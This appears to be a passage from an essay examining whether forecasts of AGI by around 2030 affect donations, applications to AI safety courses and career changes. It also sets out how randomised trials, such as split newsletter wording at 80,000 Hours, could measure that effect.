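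For people without such shares, a near date could instead reduce or delay donations. Someone who thinks AI will take their job in 2028 may want to keep their savings, or invest them in AI companies and give later.

### Applications and career changes

Applications to courses and fellowships have risen steeply, but the rise began before ChatGPT and before most people in the field expected AGI by 2030. The Cambridge course had far more applicants than expected in the summer of 2021. Its organiser thought lockdowns might have helped, since many people were stuck at home looking for something to do online. By one organiser's count in November 2022, the number of university groups with a serious AI safety programme had grown that year from 16 to around 30. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month.

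The more recent increases in applications are larger. SPAR's applications more than doubled in the first half of 2026, when predictions of near AGI were widespread. But powerful AI models, news about them and paid jobs in the field were widespread by then too, and could also have drawn applicants. One person can apply to several programmes, and AI has made applications much quicker to write, so a rise in applications overstates the rise in people who want to change careers, by an unknown amount.

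Money is the main rival explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this created a route into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. People generally can't move into a field until it has jobs. A graduate who joined a safety team in 2024 might have wanted to do so since 2019 but had no job to apply for.

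About 3,000 people credit 80,000 Hours with a career change, but some of them went into causes other than AI, and many must have changed careers before it reorganised around AGI in March 2025. The figure suggests that career advice can change careers, but it can't be used to measure the effect of talk about AGI by 2030.

The Cambridge course collected better data than most. At the end, its organisers asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. They asked both questions at the end because applicants might have exaggerated their interest to get in. But people who enjoyed a course may remember having been less interested beforehand than they were. The average increase was 10%, but it falls to about 5% if the 85 participants who didn't return the form didn't change their minds. Some participants did go on to work at machine-learning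 companies or win scholarships, but they had all volunteered for seven weeks of reading about AGI, so they may have done so without the course.

EA Cambridge could have made a better comparison. It turned away about 100 applicants to its course, partly because it had too few facilitators, and its organiser thought many of those applicants were good. If it had chosen at random among applicants of similar quality, it could have compared how many of the accepted and rejected applicants worked in AI safety three years later. This would have measured the effect of the whole course. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, it would also have needed some groups on the course to skip the reading on timelines.

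Individual stories, such as those of Felix Moses and the students Kairos has seen drop out, are more direct evidence, though nobody can count them. A near date for AGI probably influences some people's decisions, and may influence a few people strongly. But a student who leaves a degree and mentions 2028 may also have a job offer, a stipend and friends in Berkeley, and may not know which reason mattered most.

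### What a proper test would need

Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a trial with colleagues on how beliefs about technological progress affect what people decide to learn. It was due to finish in September 2026, and the researchers sealed the design so that participants wouldn't see it. If they changed people's expectations about AI and then recorded what those people chose to study, the results will be more relevant to the student's career decision than those of Menon and Zhang, who asked about job loss.

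80,000 Hours could test its own wording without misleading anyone by including Todd's 40% estimate in the newsletter it sends to half of its subscribers and leaving it out for the other half. If 1% of readers normally ask for career advice, it would need about 163,000 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%, and it has more than 500,000 subscribers.

MIRI couldn't run this test with a drive the size of its last one. If it sent each half of its audience a different version of the appeal and got 350 donors in all, one version would have to attract about 35% more donors than the other before the difference was likely to stand out from chance. To compare the amounts given, it would need even more people, because one donor who gave as much as Buterin would decide the result in favour of whichever version that donor received.

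Readers who ask for advice also may not change jobs. 80,000 Hours would have to follow both groups of readers for at least a couple of years to find out who did, and Jurkovic doesn't expect there to be that much time before AGI.
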